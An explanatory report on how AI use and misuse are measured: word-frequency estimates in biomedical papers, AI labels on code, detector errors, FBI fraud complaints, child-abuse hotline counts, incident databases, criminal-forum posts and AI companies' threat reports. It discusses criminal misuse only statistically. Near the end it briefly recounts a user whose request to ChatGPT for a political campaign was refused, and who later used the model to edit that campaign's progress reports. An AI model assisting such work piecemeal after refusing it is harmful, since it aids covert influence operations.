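*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) estimates AI use without needing samples of AI text. It identifies words that became more common in biomedical abstracts than earlier years would predict, and treats the excess as a minimum for AI use. It concludes that at least 10% of abstracts in 2024 had been processed with a language model. The true share can be much higher. In the marker-word example, AI wrote 20% of the documents, but the excess is only 1.9 points.

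Holzwarth and colleagues raised that minimum by setting the unknown frequency of a word in abstracts written with AI to 100%, the highest it could be. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", while the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%, so the AI share must be at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%. They then counted papers with at least one word from a long list. Nearly every paper written with AI should contain one of these words, so 100% is a fair approximation and the minimum comes close to the true share.

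They applied this to 1.2 million open-access papers and estimated that 89% of those published in December 2025 showed signs of AI writing or editing. That figure counts any paper with some AI-assisted text. When they took a random 255-word passage from each paper, the estimate fell to 40%. The share was highest for passages from discussion sections (68%) and lowest for those from methods sections (32%). These figures are shares of papers or passages, so they are not comparable with Liang's shares of text.

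The weakest part of the estimate is the prediction of how people would write without AI. In a version of the analysis with a fixed word list, 83% of papers contained a listed word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues used these figures and the earlier trend to put the AI share for 2025 at 68%. But if 90% of papers written without AI now contained a listed word, because scientists had picked up the vocabulary, the share would be (95 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 50%. The researchers tested their method on simulated data and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the test took the human frequencies as known, so it did not check how well the method predicts them.

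Scientists in different countries also used the listed words at different rates before ChatGPT. In 2022, 91% of British papers contained at least one. An analyst who assumed the worldwide figure of 83% would conclude that AI had a part in about 71% of British papers in 2025, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues, using Britain's own trend, got 28%. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) proposes checking the mixture method by running it on papers from 2021, when the answer should be close to zero, and by giving each country and field its own human baseline.

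Surveys offer some support for the high figures. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for help with writing. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of papers from 2025 as a whole show signs of AI. The two figures shouldn't match exactly, because a paper with five authors will show signs of AI if any one of them used it.

### Code on GitHub

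Programmers and their coding agents often label AI's work. On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, developers save changes in batches called commits. Claude Code can add a line to a commit's description that names Claude as co-author. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, found 7.8 million commits with that line.

Other researchers have calculated what share of coding work carries such labels. Nesbitt's *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) covers all public commits. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily count of agents' work, checked the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated how many of 128,018 projects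 had adopted an agent. GitHub can also use its own records, which include private projects. Its figure is reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Focus | Public commits by Claude Code | March 2026 | 4.5% |
| Nesbitt | Commits with an AI label in widely used projects | July 2026 | 5.3% |
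| Amplifying | Public pull requests with a sign of an agent | December 2026 | 17.8% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects that have adopted an agent | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| GitHub | Pull requests that began as an agent's draft | September 2026 | Over 40% |

The figures rise steeply in every source that has data for more than one date. AI Focus's figure was 0.7% in September 2025, Nesbitt's was 0.48% in August 2025, and GitHub's was 17% in March 2026. The levels depend on what each source counts. A project with one labelled commit among thousands may count as an adopter, and an agent's pull request counts the same whether it changes one line or a whole program.

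The choice of projects also affects the measured share. The analyst firm RedMonk found AI labels on under 1% of commits to 15 large projects in the first half of 2026. Nesbitt looked for the same two kinds of label and found them on 0.54% of commits in RedMonk's projects but 3.57% in the larger set. A single company can also dominate a category. In NuGet, a collection of packages for Microsoft's programming tools, 6.84% of commits had a label, but the share was 0.88% without the projects run by Microsoft.

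#### What the labels miss

Coding agents leave different traces, and searching for only one kind can miss nearly all of an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to late 2025, found by combining methods. Searching only for Claude's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The paper also compares its results with an earlier count of pull requests, which included 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. The paper's own data contained only 843 Codex commits. Codex works through pull requests, and projects often merge these in a way that deletes the agent's name from the commit.

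Commit totals are a poor basis for estimating how much code AI writes, because even counts of the same agent differ widely. AI Focus reports 2.6 million commits by Claude Code in one week of March 2026, while Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 in the five months from December 2025. Their archive is missing some recent commits, and they exclude copies of projects. Amplifying warns in its *Coding Agents Index* that some of its estimates can swing by 30 to 40% between runs.

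GitHub's figures probably leave out some agents as well. GitHub counted 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. Combined with the two shares, that count implies that pull requests with no sign of an agent rose from about 90 million to as many as 165 million. Developers writing more code themselves may explain some of that rise, but GitHub describes its count of agents' work as a minimum (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

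Unlabelled AI code also complicates research on how coding agents affect programmers. Quispe and Xu found that developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages in the month they adopted Claude Code, compared with a previous average of 0.9 a month. About two thirds of the increase remained after the researchers removed every commit that named Claude. They describe the remaining commits as the developers' unassisted work, but some may contain unlabelled AI code.

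Researchers can avoid relying on labels by examining the code itself. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are small blocks of code that each perform one task. They used 4,000 functions written by people and a set written by language models, including GPT-3.5. The classifier can catch code whose author removed the label, but it is subject to the same drift as the word counts, because today's models don't write code the way GPT-3.5 did.

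### Detectors and false accusations

Schools, publishers and employers often want to know whether a particular person used AI, which the mixture method can't determine. In the example of 1,000 documents, 24 contain the marker word. Anyone who treated the word as proof would wrongly accuse 4 writers and miss 180 of the 200 documents that AI wrote. The 20% estimate would still be correct because it depends only on the totals.

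Commercial detectors use far more evidence than one word, but they still make mistakes. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis on the mixture method, cites detectors' unstable performance as a reason not to classify documents individually. Holzwarth and colleagues excluded one detector from their review of earlier estimates because it had reported heavy AI use in papers from before 2022.

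The share of accusations that are false depends on how common AI use is, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 100 of 1,000 students used AI, the detector flags 80 of them and 45 innocent students. If only 20 used AI, it flags 16 of them and 49 innocent students, so three quarters of the accusations are false.

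Researchers who study a large collection can run their method on documents written before ChatGPT, measure the error and correct for it. A teacher with one essay can't do that, so drafts, notes or a conversation with the student would be much better evidence than a detector's score.

### Why AI text is not evidence of misuse

Even a correct detection of AI use is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 5,229 researchers in which 28% had used AI to edit a paper and only 8% to write a first draft. Similarly, whether someone used a chatbot to write a complaint about an overcharge doesn't establish whether the overcharge was real.

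AI use is also highest where people have the most to gain from help with English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without an English-speaking majority showed signs of AI, compared with 37% from countries with one. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports a similar pattern. A journal that treated AI wording as misconduct would mostly punish people writing in their second language.

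An AI label on code doesn't show that the code is bad. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of commits by people in the same projects. Developers may give agents easier jobs, so the lower rate doesn't prove that Claude Code writes better code.

To find misuse, researchers have to look for the harm itself. One example is invented references, which anyone can detect by checking whether the cited papers exist. Holzwarth and colleagues cite several studies that found an increase in invented references in scientific papers.

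## Fraud complaints and reports to abuse hotlines

Counting reports is another way to track harm directly. Fraud victims complain to the police or a consumer agency, while technology companies and members of the public report sexual images of children to hotlines. These bodies collect reports so that police can investigate and websites can remove illegal images, and some have begun to record whether AI was involved. The accuracy of those records depends on the judgement of whoever filed the report and on how the form defines "AI".

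### The FBI's AI label

Americans report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) are labeled "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI had not published AI losses before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there are no earlier figures to compare them with.

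A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if it contains no evidence that the criminal used AI. If a chatbot wrote the email that tricked a woman into giving away her password, and she didn't suspect that AI was involved, her complaint doesn't get the label. If a man bought shares in an AI company that didn't exist, his complaint could get the label even if the fraudster had never used AI.

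The share of complaints with the label varies widely by type of crime:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
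| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The two lowest shares are for crimes that rely heavily on written messages. In business email compromise, for example, a criminal may pose as a company's chief executive and ask an employee to send money. The FBI warns that chatbots can quickly produce such emails. The shares may be low because criminals still rarely use chatbots for this, or because a well-written email gives the employee no clue that AI wrote it. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment is easier to recognise as AI, at least afterwards.

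Complainants aged 17 or under mentioned AI in 2.7% of complaints, compared with 1.6% for those aged 60 or over. Younger people may be better at spotting AI, or they may be victims of different crimes. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the AI-labelled complaints, so outsiders can't tell what the other two fifths were about.

### How many AI cases victims recognise

AI-labelled complaints account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud, or 7.3%. The FBI says this gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't show it, because the share would be the same if criminals had used AI only in frauds that made up 7.3% of losses and every victim had noticed.

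If victims recognise only some of the AI cases, the true share is

*true share* = *observed share* / *recognition rate*

The true share is about 15% if victims recognise half of the cases, about 29% if they recognise a quarter, and 73% if they recognise a tenth. Nobody has measured the recognition rate, so the complaints alone can't show which is closest.

The recognition rate can also change from year to year. Suppose criminals use AI in 100 frauds every year, and victims recognise 25 of those cases in the first year and 50 in the second. The number of AI-labelled complaints doubles, although the amount of AI fraud is the same. In September 2025 the FBI and the American Bankers Association's charitable foundation published a guide to spotting deepfake scams, so a higher count for 2026 could partly reflect better-informed victims. If fakes become more convincing, the count could instead fall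 while AI fraud grows.

The simple formula also assumes that nobody mentions AI unless the criminal used it. Allowing for such mentions gives the same formula that researchers use to estimate AI writing from marker words:

*true share* = (*observed share* − *false-mention rate*) / (*recognition rate* − *false-mention rate*)

If victims recognise a quarter of AI cases, and 3% of people whose fraud involved no AI mention it anyway, the true share is (7.3 − 3) / (25 − 3), or about 20%, instead of the 29% estimated without false mentions. False mentions are probably more common in investment fraud than in most crimes, because fraudsters often offer fake investments in AI.

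Investigators could narrow the range by randomly sampling complaints with and without the label and examining the messages, recordings and videos that victims kept. This would work better for video than for text, since software can't reliably tell whether AI wrote an individual email. Records seized from fraudsters would be better evidence.

### Why AI-labelled losses are larger

The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with $21,000 for all complaints. This difference does not necessarily mean that AI makes fraud twice as profitable.

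Most of the difference in average loss comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, by far the costliest common type, makes up 19% of AI-labelled complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Outside investment fraud, the average losses are close, at about $14,500 with the label and $13,100 overall. If investment fraud had also been 7% of AI-labelled complaints, their average loss would have been about $24,000.

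Within investment fraud, the average loss was still about $145,000 for complaints with the AI label and $118,500 overall. AI may have helped criminals take more from each victim. Selection bias could also explain the gap, because people who lose their savings have more reason than people who lose $200 to work out how the fraud was done and describe it at length.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Out of 1,000 frauds, 100 cost the victim $100,000 each and 900 cost $10,000 each, and AI makes no difference to the losses. Half of the victims with large losses mention AI, but only a tenth of the others do. The average loss is then about $42,000 among those who mention AI and $19,000 among all victims, a gap similar to the one in the FBI's figures.

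For the same reason, the 7.3% is less certain as a share of losses than as a share of cases. If people with large losses are more likely to recognise AI, dividing by an average recognition rate gives too high an estimate. The observed share of complaints is 6.0%.

### Fraud reports in Britain and to the FTC

The City of London Police's first annual assessment of fraud reports covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the financial year 2025/26. It draws on victims' reports and discusses criminals' growing use of AI. According to Sims, in *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*, it covers reports in which victims identified AI as a factor. Like the American figures, the British ones therefore depend on victims recognizing that AI was used.

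British fraud reports come from two systems. Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, about eight months into the financial year, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud*. The Office for Statistics Regulation had found gaps in how the police checked the quality of Action Fraud's data, and in *What we found* it expected the replacement to have a significant effect on how fraud is recorded. A change in the number of AI cases between 2024/25 and 2026/27 could therefore come from the new system.

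The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, runs a second American complaint system. Its main categories, such as investment scams and impostor scams, describe the fraudster's story rather than the technology used. A summary of 2025 fraud by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, takes its figure for investment scam losses, $7.9 billion, from the FTC but its figure for AI-driven fraud from the FBI. The FTC's total is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, which gives some support to the overall scale of investment fraud, although some victims may have complained to both agencies. The FTC's total cannot be used to check the 7.3% figure.

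### Amazon's million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. American technology companies must by law report it when they become aware of it. Companies sent more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, so these reports mostly reflect what companies look for and how they fill in the form, while reports to the FBI reflect what victims notice.

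The number of reports related to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which accounts for most of that year's 22-fold increase. According to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by The Star, these reports came from data Amazon had gathered from outside sources, including the public web, to train AI models. Before training, Amazon used software to compare the files with a database of known abuse images of real victims, then removed and reported apparent matches.

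Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They were AI-related only because Amazon found the files in data meant for training AI. Amazon also said it had deliberately set the software to accept loose matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives. The reports didn't include the files' source, so NCMEC could do nothing with them.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports, blames part of the confusion on the reporting form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". NCMEC's instructions said to tick the box when a file was believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for known images in training data and for users' written requests to a chatbot.

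NCMEC received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year, but at least 78% of them, including all 380,000 sent by Amazon, involved no AI-generated images. The public misunderstood the figure for six months after the New York Times described the reports in July 2025 as a flood of AI-made material. Supporters of a bill in the US Senate cited the article.

Pfefferkorn concluded that there are few reports of AI-generated material. NCMEC's later breakdown, first published in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), is less reassuring. All the figures in this table are minimums.

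| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division | 1,100,000 |
| A user who put an existing illegal file into an AI tool without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| AI involved in some way, but unclear how | 133,000 |
| A user who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate illegal material | 30,000 |
| Illegal files that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
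| A user who generated or possessed AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat | 3,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, the total was about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. The 2024 total may include some or all of the 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division sent that year, so AI-related reports from other companies may have grown more than fivefold, though still by much less than 22-fold.

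Those reports give a less clear picture of AI-made images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the row for reports with no written prompt. Some tools alter a picture at the press of a button, so a user who wrote nothing may still have been trying to make a new image. But these reports are weaker evidence of that than the 30,000 with a prompt.

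Unlike the FBI, NCMEC has a measure of how often the people filing reports recognise AI. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies flagged just over 11,000, about 7% as many, although the form had let them flag individual files since October 2023. Some companies may have recognised AI without flagging it. The reporting system therefore understated the number of AI-made files, although it greatly overstated the number of AI-related reports.

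Even the staff's figure of 158,000 files would be under 0.3% of the 61.8 million files that companies sent in 2025, if all 158,000 had arrived that year.

The count for 2026 will be hard to interpret too. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in the first months of the year. If they now include fewer false positives, the total number of AI-related reports could fall sharply while abuse stays the same or grows. Changes in the law can instead make reports rise. After a 2024 law required companies to report child sex trafficking, their reports of it rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to the law. Unlike the AI checkbox, the category for trafficking on NCMEC's form was clear.

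### How the Internet Watch Foundation counts AI images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual images of children online and works to remove them. Its staff look at the images, so its counts don't depend on companies ticking a box to mark them as AI-generated. Of the 449,298 illegal images it recorded in 2025, 4,586 (1%) were realistic and AI-generated, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

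How fast AI-generated child sexual abuse material grew in 2025 depends on what one counts. The IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports containing AI material, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives the number of videos. *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the 14% rise in images and videos together, from which the approximate figures for 2024 follow.

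| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| AI images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | About −35% |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |

In 2025 the IWF found far more AI-generated videos than in 2024 but about a third fewer images. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. That is nearly three times the 2025 rate and about 80% above the 2024 rate, so the low 2025 figure makes the increase look steeper.

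The counts also depend on where the IWF looks. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains that a team of 17 analysts answers outside reports and searches the internet. One web page can hold thousands of images, so a single discovery can change a year's total. Analysts don't go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces, and the IWF told Desmarais that the true amount is probably significantly greater than what it finds.

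AI images are also getting harder to recognise. The IWF labels an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says so, or if its creator has left information about how they made it. Analysts used to look for an overly polished style as well, but in 2025 they found that many AI images looked like ordinary, imperfect photographs. They often recognise an image as AI-generated only because they know the victim it depicts. They would probably count a convincing image of a child they had never seen as a photograph, which could explain some of the fall in AI images in 2025. The 1% is therefore better read as a minimum.

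#### Reports from children

The IWF and Childline, a British helpline for children, also run Report Remove, where under-18s can ask for help with sexual images of themselves. Since 2025 they have been able to flag images they believe are fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. The number that analysts confirmed as illegal rose from 221 to 268.

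The rise may partly reflect more young people using the service or learning about the option, which was new in 2025. The option also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software, so the figures include more than AI images. But a child is better placed than a fraud victim to recognize a fake, because a child usually knows whether they posed for a picture, while someone who receives a persuasive email can't know who or what wrote it.

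## Incident databases, criminal-forum counts and company threat reports

Fraud complaints and hotline reports come from victims or people who came across illegal material. Other counts of AI misuse come from people who look for it, such as journalists, security firms that monitor criminals' chat channels and AI companies that investigate suspicious accounts. These counts can include harms that no victim would report, such as propaganda, but they also rise when those people look harder or in new places.

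### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public list of events in which AI reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts over 750 entries, drawn from more than 3,000 reports. By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1,618.

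*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a post by one of the editors, lists 109 new entries from February to April 2026. Atherton's next roundup lists 148 from May to July, a rise of 36%. The three-month count had risen slowly before that, from 101 in August to October 2025 to 108 in November to January.

Atherton warns that the clusters in these lists don't measure how often harm occurs. For example, reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political manipulation.

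Many other entries also describe old events. By the dates in Atherton's lists, only 56 of the 148 events happened between May and July. Whether incidents seem to be rising or falling depends on how an analyst uses those dates:

| What is counted | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New entries, whenever the event happened | 109 | 148 | +36% |
| Events in those months, entered by the end of them | 45 | 56 | +24% |
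| Events in those months, entered by the end of July | 73 | 56 | −23% |

The last row differs because editors entered another 28 events from February to April during the following three months. A chart by event date drawn at the end of July would have shown a fall of almost a quarter, only because editors had not yet entered all the recent events.

The second row is the fairest comparison because it gives the editors the same amount of time for each period. The increase still depends on where they searched. Without the Kosovo entries, the count rises only from 44 events to 48. Kosovo held an election in June, so some of its extra cases probably reflect a real burst of fake videos.

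Doctors also report cases of disease late, and epidemiologists use past delays to estimate how many recent cases have yet to be reported, a method called nowcasting. Sean McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the database, proposed similar measures for AI incidents in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a US government workshop. The count for the previous period grew from 45 to 73. If the count for May to July grows in the same proportion, it will reach about 91 by the end of October. One earlier period is far too little data for a reliable estimate, but a longer record of delays could make such estimates useful.

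The number of entries also depends on funding. McGregor (2026) wrote in *Funding the AIID* that the database had always run on a tight budget and was looking for sponsors. If a sponsor paid for two more editors, the number of entries would probably rise even without an increase in harm from AI.

The database counts each incident as one entry, whatever the size of the harm. An automated system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 people from a chat service by mistake is one entry, and so is an AI image that won a photography competition. The total is best read as the number of stories that journalists published and editors found time to process. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* charts the database's annual totals, with a warning that the true number is probably higher and that past years' figures keep changing.

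### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which uses software instead of editors to search a large collection of online news, group articles about the same event and label each event. An *incident* is an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and a *hazard* is one in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. By early May 2026, AIM held about 14,700 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database.

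Much of that difference comes from how broadly the software interprets harm. In October 2026 Barclays announced that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, mainly because AI had made its work more efficient. The OECD's monitor labelled this an incident, on the grounds that AI had caused harm through job losses. The label is defensible, but the monitor's total therefore mixes redundancies at a bank with data theft and deepfakes. Barclays also supplied the explanation for the cuts itself, and software that reads news articles can't check it.

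Other labels are harder to defend:

- A South Korean financial group used AI to detect phone scams and prevented losses. The monitor labelled this an incident.
- Researchers in Australia tested an app to detect infections early in children with cancer. The monitor labelled this a hazard, although its own explanation mentions only possible benefits.
- In July, the monitor labelled an account of job losses an incident while noting that the claim was anonymous and unverified.
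- Two entries in October describe AI's discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One is labelled an incident and the other a hazard.

The total can count one event twice, as in the PHP example. It also includes forecasts, which the monitor can list as hazards. On the day of the Barclays entry, it listed a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers. Each entry adds one to the total, but only the Barclays entry concerns planned job cuts.

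The OECD's total rose to about 17,000 by mid-September and 18,600 by late October. It grew by about 17 entries a day from May to mid-September and about 43 a day after that. The rate may have risen because newspapers wrote more about AI, the OECD changed its software, or the software added older events. Harm from AI probably did not become two and a half times as frequent in a few weeks.

The count can rise simply because there is more AI news, even if a smaller share of that news involves harm. If the monitor found 10,000 news events about AI in one year and labeled 10% of them incidents or hazards, it would add 1,000 entries. If it found 20,000 the next year and labeled 8%, it would add 1,600, or 60% more. Something like this may be happening, because the OECD notes on the site that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

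That share isn't a rate of harm either, because more articles about new AI products would lower it without making anyone safer. The number of times people used AI would be a better denominator, but no one has that figure for the whole world.

### Can software classify incidents as well as experts?

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database, for example by type of risk and severity of harm. Its results have appeared in the *World Disasters Report* and Time magazine. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested eight models against two expert reviewers on ten incidents, using five classification schemes.

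The reviewers first worked separately, which allowed the researchers to measure how often experts agree. For ratings on a scale, such as severity, they used a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (*observed disagreement* / *disagreement expected by chance*)

This κ weights each disagreement by the squared gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers' κ was only 0.31 for severity, so their disagreement was 69% as large as chance would produce. It was 0.56 for the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. Charts that show AI incidents becoming more or less severe therefore depend on ratings that two experts often disagree on.

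The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on one answer for each rating. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those answers. On three of the five schemes, several models agreed with the settled answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On the EU's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five schemes.

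This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers tested the instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them. They plan to set aside other incidents for later tests.

Second, matching a settled answer is easier than matching an individual reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers is right 80% of the time and they never make the same mistake. They will agree with each other on about 64% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8). If their settled answers are always right, a model that is right 64% of the time will match those answers as often as the reviewers match each other, although it is less accurate than either reviewer.

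The pilot used ten incidents, so one changed answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. Its results support using a model to sort a long list roughly, but not to detect small changes in severity. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and new instructions, which could change the tracker's trends even without new incidents. Better classification also can't add missing events, and MIT warns users that the data depend on what people submit.

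### Posts on criminal forums

Criminals advertise AI tools to each other in online forums and chat channels, which security firms monitor for their customers. Flashpoint found 17.4 million posts about AI and illicit activity in October 2026, up 97% from 8.8 million in September (*AI Threat Report*, 2026).

Crime using AI is very unlikely to have doubled in a month. The simplest alternative explanation is repeated advertising. Flashpoint found 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on the messaging app Telegram in October, up from 6.3 million, which accounts for most of the rise in the overall total. Flashpoint acknowledges that sellers often post the same advert in many channels, so the number of posts doesn't show how many sellers or products there are.

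A small number of sellers can produce a large number of posts. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 sellers who each use a program to post one advert a day in 200 channels would produce six million posts in a 30-day month. If they posted twice a day, the count would double to 12 million without any new sellers, customers or crimes.

The count could also have doubled for other reasons:

- Flashpoint may have begun to monitor more channels.
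- It may have changed its search terms. It says that these evolve as the threat changes, but not whether they changed in October.
- Criminals may have talked more about AI because of news or new models, as everyone else does.
- Total traffic in the channels may have grown. Flashpoint doesn't publish the total number of posts, so outsiders can't tell whether the share about AI rose.

Flashpoint's own figures suggest that the increase was uneven. Posts about using AI to get past identity checks, for example with deepfakes, fell by 11% in October to about one million, still 2.6 times the July figure. A general surge in criminals' use of AI would probably have increased these posts too, since identity fraud is one of the most obvious uses.

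A post is also only a seller's claim, and some sellers of criminal tools presumably cheat their customers. In October, one seller advertised an AI agent for hacking and claimed to have used it against real targets. Flashpoint describes that claim as unverified.

Flashpoint sells this kind of monitoring, and its report ends with an invitation to request a demonstration, so a figure that doubles in a month helps it attract customers. The count may still be accurate, and Flashpoint deserves credit for publishing the caveats and the 11% fall. But outsiders can't repeat the count because they have neither the posts nor the search terms. The number of different sellers, with repeated adverts removed, would be much more informative. Lightcast already removes duplicates from its job-advert data.

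### Threat reports from AI companies

AI companies can see what people who misuse their models type into them, which journalists and security firms usually can't. OpenAI bans accounts that it links to fraud or covert propaganda and publishes reports on some of them. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one apparent attempt to recruit American officials and analysts.

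These case studies describe how criminals use AI, which complaint forms do not record. In one scam, workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages between supervisors and staff, and produce daily reports on how much money they might get from each victim. The chats suggested that the scam had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures because its main evidence was what the scammers wrote.

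The reports also show how small a part AI can play in a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a second fake research centre, which published mostly original work by real employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators of both campaigns used AI, but counting the campaigns as AI propaganda would exaggerate how much they depended on it.

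OpenAI's reports describe bans of "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts, but they don't give the total number of accounts it banned for misuse or investigated. The number of cases can't substitute for these totals. The February report covered seven cases, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two, the August report on the fake institute covered one, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covered two. The drop after February probably reflects a change to shorter reports, not a fall in misuse.

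OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. Nine of these twelve were influence campaigns and only two were scams, whereas the FBI received thousands of AI-labelled complaints about investment fraud alone in 2025. The June report describes one group of accounts that criticised American data centres, which OpenAI needs. A second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and had links to a network that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts investigators found drew little or no response. OpenAI had good reason to expose the campaigns but also a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders can't tell whether it left more harmful cases unpublished.

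Each company's reports mostly cover only its own models, but the people it bans often use several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that this was becoming more common. In the February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The progress reports also described running Chinese models on the operators' own equipment, where no AI company could see the conversations. Without the editing requests, OpenAI might have recorded a successful refusal and never learned about the rest.

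Threat reports probably overrepresent careless users. The people in these cases pasted internal reports and victims' details into an American company's chatbot, and in isolated instances gave their occupation as "scammer". Someone who asks only for a polite letter in good English is hard to tell apart from other customers.

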